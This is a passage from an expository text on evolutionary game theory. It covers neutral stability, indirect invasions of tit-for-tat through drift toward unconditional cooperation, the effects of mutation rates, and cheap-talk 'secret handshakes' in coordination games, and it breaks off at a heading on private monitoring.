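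Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy (2012) ran another experiment with ordinary rock-paper-scissors, using a loss of 1 and a gain of 3, 1 or 0.1. The equal mixture is an ESS in the first case, only neutrally stable in the second and neither in the third. In 30 sessions, each with eight people and 100 rounds, average play was close to equal thirds in all three cases. The typical distance from the equilibrium in each round was about what chance would produce when the gain was 3 or 1, and larger when it was 0.1. According to the summary of these results in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), the study reported no evidence of cycles.

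Cason and colleagues suspected that the usual laboratory procedure, in which everyone chooses at once and then waits for the result, might hide cycles. They built software that let people adjust their strategies almost continuously. Each of the 88 participants played against the average strategy of a group of eight, and a coloured map on the screen showed what every mixture would currently earn. Periods lasted three minutes. In one treatment, a new choice took effect at once. In another, a player's strategy moved gradually towards the chosen point, taking ten seconds to change from one pure strategy to another. Two further treatments divided the period into 20 rounds, one allowing only pure strategies and the other any mixture.

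All the games had the same equilibrium, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and equilibrium payoff, 48. In the stable game, the equilibrium was an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). In the unstable games, every alternative strategy did better against itself than the equilibrium strategy did against that alternative. The two unstable games were mirror images of each other, so the population should cycle in opposite directions in them.

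With gradual adjustment, the cycles were easy to see. In a typical three-minute period of an unstable game, the group went around the equilibrium ten or eleven times, and the cycles hardly shrank. They ran in the predicted direction and reversed in the mirror-image game. Average play was closer to the Nash equilibrium than to equal thirds. Where the Nash equilibrium and the TASP differed, average play was closer to the TASP.

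In theory, the group in the stable game should converge to the ESS. Its cycles were consistently smaller than those in the unstable games, but they did not die out. Cason and colleagues point out that cycles can persist around an ESS if people adjust in large enough steps. This explanation fits the theory of learning in rounds, but it is less obvious here because gradual adjustment should keep the steps small. A group of eight is also small enough for one person's choices to disturb the average noticeably.

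Cason and colleagues found weak cycles or none in the treatments with separate rounds, as earlier studies had. But *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects what it describes as two mathematical mistakes in the method for counting cycles, searches the whole range of possible strategies, and finds significant cycles in all of these treatments as well.

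## What can upset a convention that is only neutrally stable?

Under a neutrally stable convention, some groups of experimenters may earn exactly as much as the incumbents. Learning neither spreads nor removes such a group, so its share changes only by chance or through further experiments, a process known as drift. Drift is harmless if every strategy that can spread this way is as secure as the convention. Otherwise, the population may become open to a third strategy that could not have invaded the original convention.

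### Why many games have no ESS

A strategy for a game with several moves says what to do in every possible situation, including the many that never arise under a settled convention. An alternative that differs from the convention only in those situations earns the same as the convention against either of the two, so the convention cannot be an ESS. According to van Veelen (2010), in *But Some Neutrally Stable Strategies are More Neutrally Stable than Others*, games in which players move in sequence typically have no ESS, though they may well have an NSS. The best-known case is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Selten and Hammerstein with showing in 1984 that it has no ESS, and Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak with showing in 1995 that it has infinitely many NSSs.

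One remedy is to treat strategies as the same if they behave alike against every possible partner. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma that either player can decline, declining while planning to cooperate and declining while planning to defect can count as one strategy. Another remedy is Selten's limit ESS (1983), a strategy that ESSs approach in a series of slightly altered games where players occasionally make mistakes, as those mistakes become ever rarer.

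Merging strategies does not help when they behave alike under the convention but differently against some outsider, as with two cooperative strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### From tit-for-tat to defection in two steps

As before, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each round the same two players continue with probability 0.9, so they play ten rounds on average. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the first round counting for 10% of the total.

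| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player uses tit-for-tat** | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| **Player always cooperates** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Player always defects** | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |

A defector gets 5 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and 1 in every later round, which gives 0.1 · 5 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.4.

Tit-for-tat is neutrally stable here because every alternative best reply ties with it. Anyone who ever defects against tit-for-tat averages less than 3. Defecting in every other round, for example, earns 2.63. An alternative best reply must therefore always cooperate with tit-for-tat. Two people who play such replies never see a defection, so they also cooperate with each other and earn 3.

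Unconditional cooperation is one of these replies. Its share can drift up or down without affecting anyone's payoff, but it changes what a defector would earn. If a share q of the population always cooperates and the rest play tit-for-tat, a rare defector earns

5q + 1.4(1 − q) = 1.4 + 3.6q.

A rare defector earns more than the residents' 3 once q, the share of unconditional cooperators, is above 4/9, or about 44%. Below that level, residents still do better than defectors as long as the defectors' share of the population stays under a threshold, called the invasion barrier. The barrier shrinks as unconditional cooperators spread. If the ratio of the two cooperative strategies stays fixed, it is 94% when everyone plays tit-for-tat, 58% when 30% always cooperate, 26% when 40% do, and zero when 4/9 do.

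Defectors cannot enter a population of tit-for-tat players, but they can after a neutral strategy has spread through it, which game theorists call an indirect invasion.

Defectors who can enter a population may still fail to take it over. As they spread, they harm unconditional cooperators more than they harm tit-for-tat players, who lose only the first round. The mix of cooperators then shifts back towards tit-for-tat, and the defectors may run out of people to exploit. The next table shows what happens under the replicator equation when a very small number of defectors arrive.

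| Unconditional cooperators when defectors arrive | Highest share that defectors reach | Final population |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | They decline from the start | 30% always cooperate, 70% tit-for-tat |
| 60% | 21% | 26% always cooperate, 74% tit-for-tat |
| 80% | 79% | 1% always cooperate, 99% tit-for-tat |
| 90% | 100% | Everyone defects |

If t, c and d are the shares of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators and defectors, the population ends in defection when 16t < 2c + d and returns to cooperation when 16t > 2c + d. A few defectors can therefore take over only if unconditional cooperators make up more than 8/9 of the population, or 89%. If the share of unconditional cooperators is between 44% and 89%, an attempted invasion strengthens the convention because it removes some of them, and they would not have punished defection.

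### How far chance can carry a neutral strategy

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, where chance has no effect and a mix of the two cooperative strategies stays as it is. In a finite population, some people have more imitators or offspring than others by chance, even when all earn the same.

If one person in a population of N tries a neutral strategy, and nobody experiments again, the strategy eventually takes over with probability 1/N. This is because everyone will eventually have copied their behaviour, directly or through others, from a single member of the original population. With no payoff differences, each of the N members is equally likely to be the source.

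A similar argument gives the chance that a lone newcomer's type spreads to a given share of a population of N. Under pure drift, its expected share stays at 1/N. If it reaches a share s with probability p and dies out otherwise, then ps = 1/N, so p = 1/(sN). In a population of 100 made up of tit-for-tat players and one unconditional cooperator, unconditional cooperation has about a 2.2% chance of spreading past 44%, a 1.1% chance of reaching 89%, and a 1% chance of taking over completely. If it reaches half the population, it has a 50% chance of taking over the rest.

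Neutral takeovers begin as often in a large population as in a small one. If the population size N is ten times as large, each newcomer is a tenth as likely to take over, but ten times as many people are experimenting. Each one takes longer, however, because the typical duration of a takeover grows in proportion to N.

Selection favors a strategy if a single player using it has a greater than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a single tit-for-tat player in a population of 100 defectors takes over with probability 0.013, slightly more than 1/100.

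### Which neutrally stable conventions are safe?

Drift is sometimes harmless. In the earlier example, a population that follows X may drift to Y or to any mix of the two, but Z earns less than both at every mix. But if X is tit-for-tat and Y is unconditional cooperation, the third strategy's payoff rises from 1.4 to 5 as the population drifts from X to Y.

Matthijs van Veelen's condition of robustness against indirect invasions separates these cases. Call y neutral to x if the two strategies earn the same against x and the same against y:

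u(y, x) = u(x, x) and u(y, y) = u(x, y).

A strategy y is better than x if y earns more against x than x does, or if they earn the same against x and y earns more against y than x does. A strategy x is neutrally stable if no strategy is better than x. It is robust if, in addition, no chain of neutral steps leads from x to a strategy that another strategy is better than. Tit-for-tat is not robust, because one neutral step leads to unconditional cooperation, and defection is better than unconditional cooperation. Every ESS is robust, because no other strategy is neutral to it and so no chain can begin.

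*Robustness against indirect invasions* shows that a strategy is robust exactly when it belongs to a minimal evolutionarily stable set, so there is no need to check every chain separately. An evolutionarily stable set is a closed set of symmetric equilibria that meets a condition for each member x. If y is an alternative best reply to x, then x does at least as well against y as y does against itself, and strictly better if y is outside the set. The set is minimal if it contains no smaller evolutionarily stable set.

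One half of the equivalence is that the strategies neutral steps can reach from a robust strategy form an evolutionarily stable set. No strategy can be better than a member of this set, since that would complete an indirect invasion. An outside strategy that ties with a member against that member must do worse in the second comparison. Otherwise it would be either better, which is ruled out, or neutral, and so already in the set. The other half is that every member of an evolutionarily stable set is robust. Neutral steps from a member stay inside the set, and no strategy is better than a member, so no chain of neutral steps can lead to a better strategy.

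Bernhard Thomas's original 1985 definition imposed the inequality only on strategies close to x. Dieter Balkenborg and Karl Schlag later imposed it on all alternative best replies. The two definitions agree because if y is neutral to x, then so is every mixture of x and y. If x were in the set and such a y were outside it, there would be a last mixture in the set, with neutral mixtures outside the set arbitrarily close to it, which would violate even the local condition. *Robustness Against Indirect Invasions in Asymmetric Games*, by Narang and Shaiju, extends the equivalence to games in which players have different roles and infinitely many strategies.

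Mixes of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators are all neutrally stable when less than 44% of the population cooperates unconditionally, but no closed set of these mixes is evolutionarily stable. There is always another neutral mix just outside the set, and extending the set to include such mixes eventually brings in some that defectors can invade.

Thomas also showed that evolutionarily stable sets are asymptotically stable as a whole. This can be seen from the earlier measure V, here the population's distance from a strategy x in the set. Near x, V never rises under the replicator equation, and it falls whenever the population is outside the set. The population therefore stays near x and approaches the set, though it may arrive at a different member. Drift can then move it around within the set, but only a disturbance large enough to overcome selection can push it out.

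### Stepping stones in repeated games

Van Veelen (2007), in *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*, found that no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is robust when the game is likely enough to continue, and that there are generally paths out of equilibrium toward both more and less cooperation. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) extends the result to other repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict. For every equilibrium, a neutral strategy can drift in and give a second strategy an advantage.

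*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) explains why an equilibrium in which everyone plays the same pure strategy can be upset. If people cooperate in such an equilibrium, something must deter them from defecting, usually a threat to defect in return. While everyone complies, nobody carries out the threat, so a person who has lost the ability to punish does as well as the rest. If enough people lose that ability, a person can do better by defecting than by cooperating.

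Permanent defection can be upset in a different way, by suspicious tit-for-tat, a strategy that defects first and then copies the partner's previous move. Its players are indistinguishable from unconditional defectors while everyone defects, but they make it worthwhile for others to start cooperating. With the payoffs above, a newcomer who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the partner earns 2.7 per round against suspicious tit-for-tat and 0.81 against an unconditional defector, while the residents earn 1. The newcomer does better than the residents once suspicious players exceed about 10% of the population.

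These theorems prove that the paths exist, but a population might not find them, because the set of possible strategies is infinite and the right neutral strategy might be too rare to matter. García and van Veelen used simulations to test whether populations find them. They represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a list of states that each specify a move and the next state for each possible move by the partner. Mutations could add or delete a state, change its move or redirect a transition, and the number of states had no limit. Every simulated population began with everyone defecting. In each generation, the program matched players at random and gave them offspring in proportion to their payoffs.

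García and van Veelen treated a population as staying at an equilibrium while at least 90% of its members played the same strategy, so that a failed mutant didn't count as an upheaval. They also wrote an algorithm that finds the best reply to any automaton, to check whether the common strategies were equilibria. In large populations they nearly always were, but none lasted, and cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the exits from equilibrium when the population exceeded 500, and for up to 100% when it reached 1,000. In small populations, strategies that earn less sometimes take over by luck, but this becomes much rarer as the population grows.

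García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies would not end the cycles, because their result covers every deterministic strategy, however complex. The time a population spends in each phase can change, depending on which experiments people try. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compare a model with only tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection to one with every strategy based on the partner's last move. The three-strategy model overestimates cooperation because two of its three strategies are cooperative, so experiments produce cooperative strategies too often.

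Jean-Baptiste André doubts that neutral strategies matter much in nature. In *Evolutionary parsimony*, he calls a mutant that earns exactly as much as the residents "a degenerate case unlikely to occur in biological systems", and he leaves selection through such mutants out of his main model. Small changes in payoffs do break exact equality, but indirect invasions do not require it. A disadvantage much smaller than 1/N hardly affects drift, and a small advantage speeds up the first step. García and Traulsen describe a 2005 model by Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak in which tit-for-tat players lose a little payoff because their strategy is more complex. Selection then replaces them with unconditional cooperators, and the population still cycles. André's objection is stronger when small payoff differences favour the convention, as they do when a few defectors are always present.

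### When experiments never stop

So far, experiments have been rare enough for each to succeed or fail before the next begins. Torstensson (2005), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and a Refinement of the Neutral Stability Criterion*, instead adds a steady inflow of newcomers to the replicator equation. Newcomers replace a small fraction γ of the population per unit of time, with equal numbers playing each pure strategy.

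Torstensson reports that a persistent inflow of newcomers does not always drive out a strategy that another weakly dominates. In the example, strategies 1 and 2 earn 2 against each other and against themselves, but against strategy 3 the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. The inflow keeps a few strategy 3 players around, so strategy 1 always earns slightly more than strategy 2. However, the same inflow keeps adding strategy 2 players. Both effects are proportional to the inflow rate γ, so they balance at about 56% strategy 1 and 44% strategy 2, however small γ becomes.

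In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat can protect cooperation without eliminating unconditional cooperators. If a share d of the population defects, tit-for-tat players earn 0.9d more than unconditional cooperators. When equal numbers of newcomers play each of the three strategies, the inflow balances this advantage once unconditional cooperators make up about 31% of the population, which is below the 44% at which defectors begin to gain. The calculation ignores chance, so it applies only if the population is large and many people experiment in each generation.

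Simulations show the same effect. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can give up some payoff to raise the partner's by more. In one version, 100 players choose between unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation and a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. A cooperator gives up 70% of what the partner gains. If each player experiments with a probability of 0.4% or less per update, players almost always defect. If the probability is between about 2.5% and 6%, they cooperate about 90% of the time.

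When experiments are rare, generous players drift into unconditional cooperation, and defectors then take over. Frequent experiments keep a few defectors in the population, which gives generous players a strict advantage over unconditional cooperators and stops the drift. They also keep reintroducing generous players after cooperation collapses, which helps those players reach the number they need to recover. Tkadlec and colleagues add that, judging by studies with human subjects, people try new strategies far too often for the assumption of rare experiments to hold.

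Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, finds that more frequent experiments shorten cooperative periods in populations of 100. In populations of 500 or 1,000, these periods stay about as long or become longer, up to the point where random choices overwhelm selection. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spends nearly all its time cooperating if 0.5% to 5% of updates are experiments. Below 0.01%, it defects more than it cooperates. Cooperation still usually ends because players drift into being too lenient, but in a large population a diverse community of cooperators slows this drift.

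The way people punish also matters when experiments overlap. Graser and colleagues let players leave an uncooperative partner and look for another. They compare two conventions that begin with one round of defection and then cooperate. One punishes later defection by defecting forever, and the other punishes it by leaving. A strategy that never punishes is neutral to both and has the same 1/N chance of taking over in a population of N. But if defectors arrive during this drift, players who leave them end up mostly with other cooperators, and defectors increasingly meet one another. Defectors therefore need more non-punishers to take over when the convention is to leave. In simulations of 100 players across a wide range of games, the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42%, although it did not make any equilibrium robust.

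Drift toward leniency also depends on how people learn. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), each learner adjusts its own probabilities of cooperating after a partner's cooperation and after a partner's defection, in whichever direction most increases its payoff, rather than copying other learners. The 2,500 learners end up defecting unconditionally if they all adjust at the same rate, but they reach generous tit-for-tat if their rates vary enough, because the slow learners remain willing to reciprocate while the others become less forgiving.

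Players in this model occasionally do the opposite of what they intend, so leniency is no longer neutral. A player gains by cooperating more when the difference between the partner's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. Leniency therefore increases at first, but this narrows the difference, and the increase stops when the difference equals the ratio. Selection thus stops the population short of the unconditional cooperation that drift might have produced.

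### Strict conventions in the very long run

Persistent experimentation can upset even an ESS if enough people happen to experiment at once. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob analysed this possibility in 1993, as did Peyton Young separately that year. In their models, people usually play a best reply to what others have recently done but occasionally choose at random. The population then never settles permanently, so the analysis concerns how much time it spends at each convention as random choices become rare.

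In the coordination game with A and B, B players must exceed an invasion barrier of 40% of the population before others want to join them, while A players must exceed 60%. If each person independently departs from the best reply with probability ε, the chance that a population of N leaves A is roughly proportional to ε^(0.4N), and the chance that it leaves B to ε^(0.6N). As ε shrinks, the second chance becomes negligible compared with the first, so the population spends almost all its time at B, even though everyone earns 3 there and would earn 4 at A.

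Suppose each person in a group of nine plays the best reply to the previous round with probability 0.9 and the other action with probability 0.1. Four B players are enough to upset A, which happens about once every 120 rounds. Upsetting B takes six A players, which happens about once every 15,600 rounds. Over a long period, the group is therefore at B about 99% of the time.

The prediction is much less useful for a large population. With 100 people and the same rate of experimentation, the population is expected to take about 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds to leave A, so its starting point matters far more than its long-run average. A population can drift away from a neutrally stable convention much faster, because this takes only a few people experimenting one after another, instead of more than 40 at once.

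Change can also be quick if people interact only with their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose people stand in a circle and play only with the person on each side. Someone with one neighbour playing A and one playing B earns 2.5 on average by playing B and 2 by playing A. Two adjacent B players are therefore enough to convert a circle of any size, one neighbour at a time.

The result favoring B also depends on people experimenting equally often at both conventions. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that different rates can reverse such results. If people are more content at A and experiment there with probability ε² instead of ε, the chance of leaving A is roughly proportional to ε to the power 0.8N. This is smaller than the chance of leaving B, so the population spends most of its time at A.

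## How does costless communication expose inefficient conventions?

In the A/B coordination game, a convention of playing B resists any group of A players smaller than 60% of the population, although everyone would earn more if all played A. A smaller group earns less than the incumbents because its members also play A against them and get nothing. They would do better if they could recognise one another and play A only among themselves, and a round of free messages before the game can make this possible. Economists call these messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and don't commit the sender to anything.

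### The secret handshake

Suppose both players send a message, red or blue, at the same time, then choose A or B after seeing each other's message. Under the convention, everyone sends red and plays B whatever the partner sends. A few experimenters send blue. They play A with anyone else who sends blue, and B with anyone who sends red.

| | Partner is an incumbent | Partner is an experimenter |
|---|---|---|
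| **Incumbent earns** | 3 | 3 |
| **Experimenter earns** | 3 | 4 |

Experimenters earn as much against incumbents as incumbents earn against each other, and they earn more against other experimenters. The convention is therefore not neutrally stable. When experimenters make up a share ε of the population, their average payoff is ε higher than that of incumbents, so messages lower the invasion barrier from 60% to zero.

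Arthur Robson introduced this "secret handshake" in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). He argued that in any game with several ESSs, a mutant with a costless signal can invade an ESS if another has a higher payoff, because the mutant plays the old strategy with those who lack the signal and the better one with those who have it.

Impostors are no threat in the coordination game, because someone who sends blue and then plays B against an experimenter gets 2 but would get 4 by playing A. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a handshake lets cooperators enter a population of defectors, but the cooperation does not last because anyone who copies the signal and defects against them gets 5.

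Experimenters who use a message to recognize one another can also spread without benefiting the population. *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Schlag 1993) gives an example that could describe a shared task. If both people work, each gets 2. If one shirks, the shirker still gets 2 and the worker gets 1. If both shirk, they get nothing. Without messages, working is an ESS because shirkers do badly with one another. With messages, experimenters can work with each other and shirk with everyone else. They get 2 at every meeting, while incumbents get only 1 when they meet an experimenter. Everyone was already getting 2, the highest payoff in the game, so the experimenters gain ground only by lowering the incumbents' payoff. Schlag proves that when this game has two messages, no set of strategies is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics.

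### Keeping the experimenters out

Incumbents can resist the handshake by answering an unfamiliar message in a way that hurts its sender. In the coordination game, always answering blue with B doesn't do this, because the sender can also play B and get the usual 3. Always answering with A lets the sender get 4. But if incumbents play A 60% of the time and B otherwise, the sender gets 2.4 on average, whichever action he or she chooses. Experimenters then earn less than incumbents at first. If they play B with incumbents, they must make up about 18% of the population to earn as much, and the convention is neutrally stable.

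This threat works only while people remain willing to carry it out. Nobody sends blue, so someone who would answer blue with A earns the same 3 as everyone else, and the share of such people can drift. If it reaches q while the others still punish, a newcomer who sends blue and plays A earns 4q + 2.4(1 − q), which is more than 3 once q exceeds 37.5%. In a population of 100, the share has about a 2.7% chance of drifting that far from a single person. Occasional stray blue messages can speed this up, because punishing can lower the punisher's own payoff. Against a blue sender who plays B, a punisher gets 1.2 on average, while someone who answers with B gets 3.

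Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, see this drift as the main difference between the two stability conditions. Neutral stability disregards drift because it can happen in the very long run but is unlikely before then. Evolutionary stability accounts for it and so rules out inefficient conventions that leave a message unsent. They also explain why Karl Wärneryd found in 1991 that only efficient strategies are neutrally stable in simple coordination games. He considered only pure strategies, so at least one message was always unused and could serve as a handshake, and incumbents could not randomise to punish it.

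A handshake also fails if incumbents already send every message. Suppose they send red and blue equally often and always play B. Anyone who plays A after either message earns less against them, so every best reply always plays B, and the convention is neutrally stable. But the messages don't affect what people do, so their frequencies can drift too. Once blue has disappeared, experimenters can use it as a handshake. Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel based their 1995 argument for efficient outcomes on this kind of drift.

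### Conventions that reward variety

Some conventions keep every message in use because people who send rarer messages earn more. Suppose two people play A, earning 4 each, if they sent different messages, and B, earning 3 each, if they sent the same one. If half the population sends red and half sends blue, everyone earns 3.5 on average. If red becomes more common, red senders meet each other more often and earn less than blue senders. Banerjee and Weibull call messages related in this way "polite" to one another.

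With k polite messages, each sent equally often, the average payoff is 4 − 1/k. A best reply must use these messages and make the same choices after them, but it may send them with other probabilities q₁, …, q_k. Experimenters who do so earn 4 − Σqᵢ² with one another, while incumbents earn 4 − 1/k against them. The incumbents' advantage at such meetings is

Σqᵢ² − 1/k = Σ(qᵢ − 1/k)²,

which is positive unless the experimenters also send the messages equally often. If no other messages exist, the convention is an ESS. As in rock-paper-scissors when wins outweigh losses, experimenters suffer from meeting their own kind. Schlag calls this the "meeting dilemma".

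He proves that little else is evolutionarily stable when players in two-action games can send messages. His theorem applies to games in which both players always get the same payoff. The game with choices A and B would qualify if players got nothing whenever their choices differed. If both matching choices are strict conventions and one has a higher payoff, there are exactly two connected evolutionarily stable sets. One contains all the strategies that reach the highest payoff. The other is a single ESS, the polite convention that uses all n messages.

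Drift rules out the remaining inefficient conventions. If a convention leaves a message unsent, an evolutionarily stable set containing it must also contain the conventions that differ only in how people would answer that message, because these are neutral alternatives. Under one of them, people would answer in the way that best suits an experimenter, who could then send the message and get a higher payoff than the incumbents. This is impossible only if the incumbents already get the maximum payoff.

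Whether the polite convention is an ESS depends on how we define a strategy. In Schlag's model, a strategy specifies a message to send and a response to each message received. In Banerjee and Weibull's, it also specifies what the player would do after sending a different message. Strategies that differ only in this last part behave identically and earn the same payoff, so no strategy is an ESS when there is more than one message. Neutral stability and evolutionarily stable sets allow such ties.

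Neutral stability allows more outcomes, but only a few. In any two-action coordination game with n messages, Banerjee and Weibull find exactly n + 1 neutrally stable payoffs. In the game with A and B, these payoffs are 4 and 4 − 1/k for every k from 1 to n. The payoffs for mismatched choices do not affect these values.

| Messages available | Payoffs in evolutionarily stable sets | Neutrally stable payoffs |
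|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3.5, 4 | 3, 3.5, 4 |
| 3 | 3.67, 4 | 3, 3.5, 3.67, 4 |
| 10 | 3.9, 4 | 3, 3.5, 3.67, …, 3.9, 4 |

In a neutrally stable convention that gives people less than 4, every pair of messages in use must lead to A or to B, because experimenters could improve on the 60:40 mixture by playing A instead. No message in use can lead to A when both people send it, because experimenters who always sent it would then get 4 with one another.

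If the largest group of messages in use that are polite to one another has k members, experimenters who send only these, equally often, earn 4 − 1/k among themselves. Incumbents earn their usual payoff against these experimenters, so that payoff must be at least 4 − 1/k. It also cannot be higher. Every message in use leads to B with at least one member of the group, since otherwise it could be added to the group. The probabilities that a random partner's message leads to B with each of the k members therefore sum to at least 1. All messages in use earn the same, so these probabilities are equal and each is at least 1/k, which means the average payoff is at most 4 − 1/k.

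Adding a message never removes an outcome from the list of neutrally stable outcomes, because incumbents can punish the new message with the 60:40 mixture. It adds one inefficient outcome, with a payoff closer to 4 than any of the other inefficient ones. Even with infinitely many messages, the list contains only these payoffs. Strict perfection, a demanding test of whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes, permits outcomes arbitrarily close to any payoff between 2.4 and 4 if there are enough messages. Neutral stability rules out nearly all of that range, but never the original inefficient payoff of 3.

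Banerjee and Weibull also interpret messages as visible traits, such as feathers or clothes. Under a polite convention, individuals then coordinate well with those who look different from them and badly with those who look the same, so a greater variety of traits raises the average payoff.

### More than two actions

With three actions, even an evolutionarily stable population can earn far less than the best possible payoff. *Language, Meaning, and Games* (Heller, 2013) uses a game in which two players get 3 if both choose a, 2 if both choose b, 1 if both choose c, and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose that people send every message equally often, play c if the messages match, and play b if they do not. With n messages, they earn 2 − 1/n on average, which is always below 2, although 3 is possible.

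This convention is an ESS for the same reason as the polite convention, a result that goes back to Schlag. Experimenters would like to play *a* with one another, but every message might come from an incumbent, who would answer with *b* or *c*. In two-action games, near-efficiency depends on people playing the better action when their messages differ. With a third action, the population can use messages to avoid the worst outcome without ever reaching the best.

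Stefano Demichelis and Weibull argued in 2008 that a slight dislike of lying would remove inefficient stable conventions. In their model, some messages promise an action, and people prefer to keep the promise, but only when doing so makes no difference to their payoff. If two messages earn the same, nobody will use the one that involves more lying. Since an inefficient stable convention has to use every message, all messages would have to be honest. But then someone who has promised b, and hears a partner honestly promise a, would do better to break their own promise and play a.

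Heller shows that the result depends on the assumption that the penalty for lying matters only when payoffs are tied. If a lie instead reduces the sender's payoff by a small fixed amount, the inefficient ESS survives with slightly different frequencies. For example, with a penalty of 0.02 and four messages (a neutral one and a promise of each action), people send the neutral message about 26% of the time and the promises of a, b and c about 24%, 25.5% and 24.5%. The promise of a is always a lie, but those who send it meet their own message less often, which makes up for the penalty. All four messages yield a payoff of about 1.74.

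### When people disagree about the best outcome

In the games so far, everyone would prefer the same convention. Heller and Kuzmics consider people who want to coordinate but may disagree about how. Each player has a type u between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the same distribution, and learns only their own type. The two players then exchange messages before each chooses L or R. If both choose L, a player of type u gets 1 − u. If both choose R, that player gets u, and if their choices differ, both get nothing. Types below ½ prefer L and types above ½ prefer R, more strongly the further they are from ½.

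A convention in which everyone sends the same message and always plays L is also vulnerable to a handshake. Experimenters who prefer R can send an unused message and play R only if their partner sends it too. They lose nothing against incumbents and gain when they meet each other.

Heller and Kuzmics call an equilibrium communication-proof if, after exchanging messages, the players could not use another round of communication to reach a different equilibrium that is better for some types and worse for none. They prove that the communication-proof equilibria are exactly those with three properties: players never miscoordinate, they choose the option they both prefer whenever there is one, and their messages reveal which option they prefer but not how strongly.

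The last property follows from the players' incentives. If the players always coordinate, and a message leads to L with probability β, a sender of type u earns

β(1 − u) + (1 − β)u = u + β(1 − 2u).

Everyone who prefers L therefore wants β as high as possible, and everyone who prefers R wants it as low as possible, so people with weak preferences have no reason to reveal that their preferences are weak.

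Renegotiation explains the other two properties. Consider an equilibrium without messages in which types below some cutoff play L and the rest play R. If the cutoff is at most ½, the players could do better with the R rule, under which they say which option they prefer, play L if both say L, and otherwise play R. Those who prefer R now always get it. Those who prefer L get it at least as often as before, and they get R in the remaining cases instead of sometimes getting nothing. If the cutoff is above ½, the L rule, under which people play L unless both prefer R, is better in the same way.

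The table gives average payoffs if all types are equally likely.

| Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone plays the option they prefer, without messages | 0.375 |
| Everyone always plays L | 0.5 |
| The L rule or the R rule | 0.625 |
| Each pair plays the option with the higher total payoff | 0.667 |

The gap between the last two rows is the price of not being able to communicate the strength of a preference.

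Communication-proof equilibria differ only in how often people who disagree end up playing L. The L rule and the R rule are the extremes, and Heller and Kuzmics prove that both are neutrally stable. With two messages, they are also evolutionarily stable if strategies that always lead to the same behaviour are treated as the same strategy. Under the L rule, those who prefer R lose by hiding it, because they give up their only chance of coordinating on R. Those who prefer L lose by claiming to prefer R. Every pair of messages occurs, so anyone who responds to a pair with a different action fails to coordinate with incumbents. A best reply must therefore lead to the same behaviour as the convention.

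If a third message is available and incumbents treat it like the usual one, experimenters who prefer L can send the new one instead without losing anything, so the L rule is no longer an ESS. But the experimenters cannot gain from the message. Those who prefer L already get it at every meeting, and their strategy remains a best reply only if they answer a request for R by playing L.

A compromise between the two rules can be less stable. Suppose that people add a random digit, 0 or 1, to their message, and that those who disagree play L if their digits match and R otherwise. This procedure has all three properties, so it is communication-proof, and its average payoff is again 0.625 if all types are equally likely. Now suppose that experimenters who prefer R always send 1, while those who prefer L send 1 if u is below ¼ and 0 otherwise. Incumbents' digits are random, so nothing changes when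 an experimenter meets an incumbent. But when two experimenters disagree, they play L only if the one who prefers L strongly prefers it. Experimenters earn 0.656 with one another, while incumbents earn 0.625 against them, so the compromise is not neutrally stable. The experimenters' practice would not last either, because those with a weak preference for L would learn to send 1 too.

Heller and Kuzmics also call communication-proof equilibria evolutionarily stable. That is too strong for this compromise, and for the extreme rules they prove only neutral stability when there are more than two messages.

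Heller and Kuzmics do not consider neutral stability sufficient on its own. If everyone sends all the messages equally often and always plays L, every best reply also always plays L, so the convention is neutrally stable. But two people who both prefer R would gain from any new way of telling each other so, and nobody who prefers L would lose. Communication-proofness gives such pairs another round of messages, so it excludes the convention. It also assumes that incumbents do not punish someone who proposes to renegotiate. Heller and Kuzmics defend this assumption by arguing that drift can remove the punishers while nobody is proposing to renegotiate.

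## Why do many cooperative equilibria of repeated games fail the test?

So far, players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have always seen each other's actions, but members of a cartel often cannot. A firm knows its own sales, but a bad month may mean either that a rival secretly cut its prices or that demand was weak, and the rival does not know what the firm has seen. Game theorists call this private monitoring. The equilibria they have used most often to sustain cooperation under private monitoring leave players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Heller shows that this indifference allows a few experimenters to move the population away from the equilibrium.

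### Why private signals make cooperation hard

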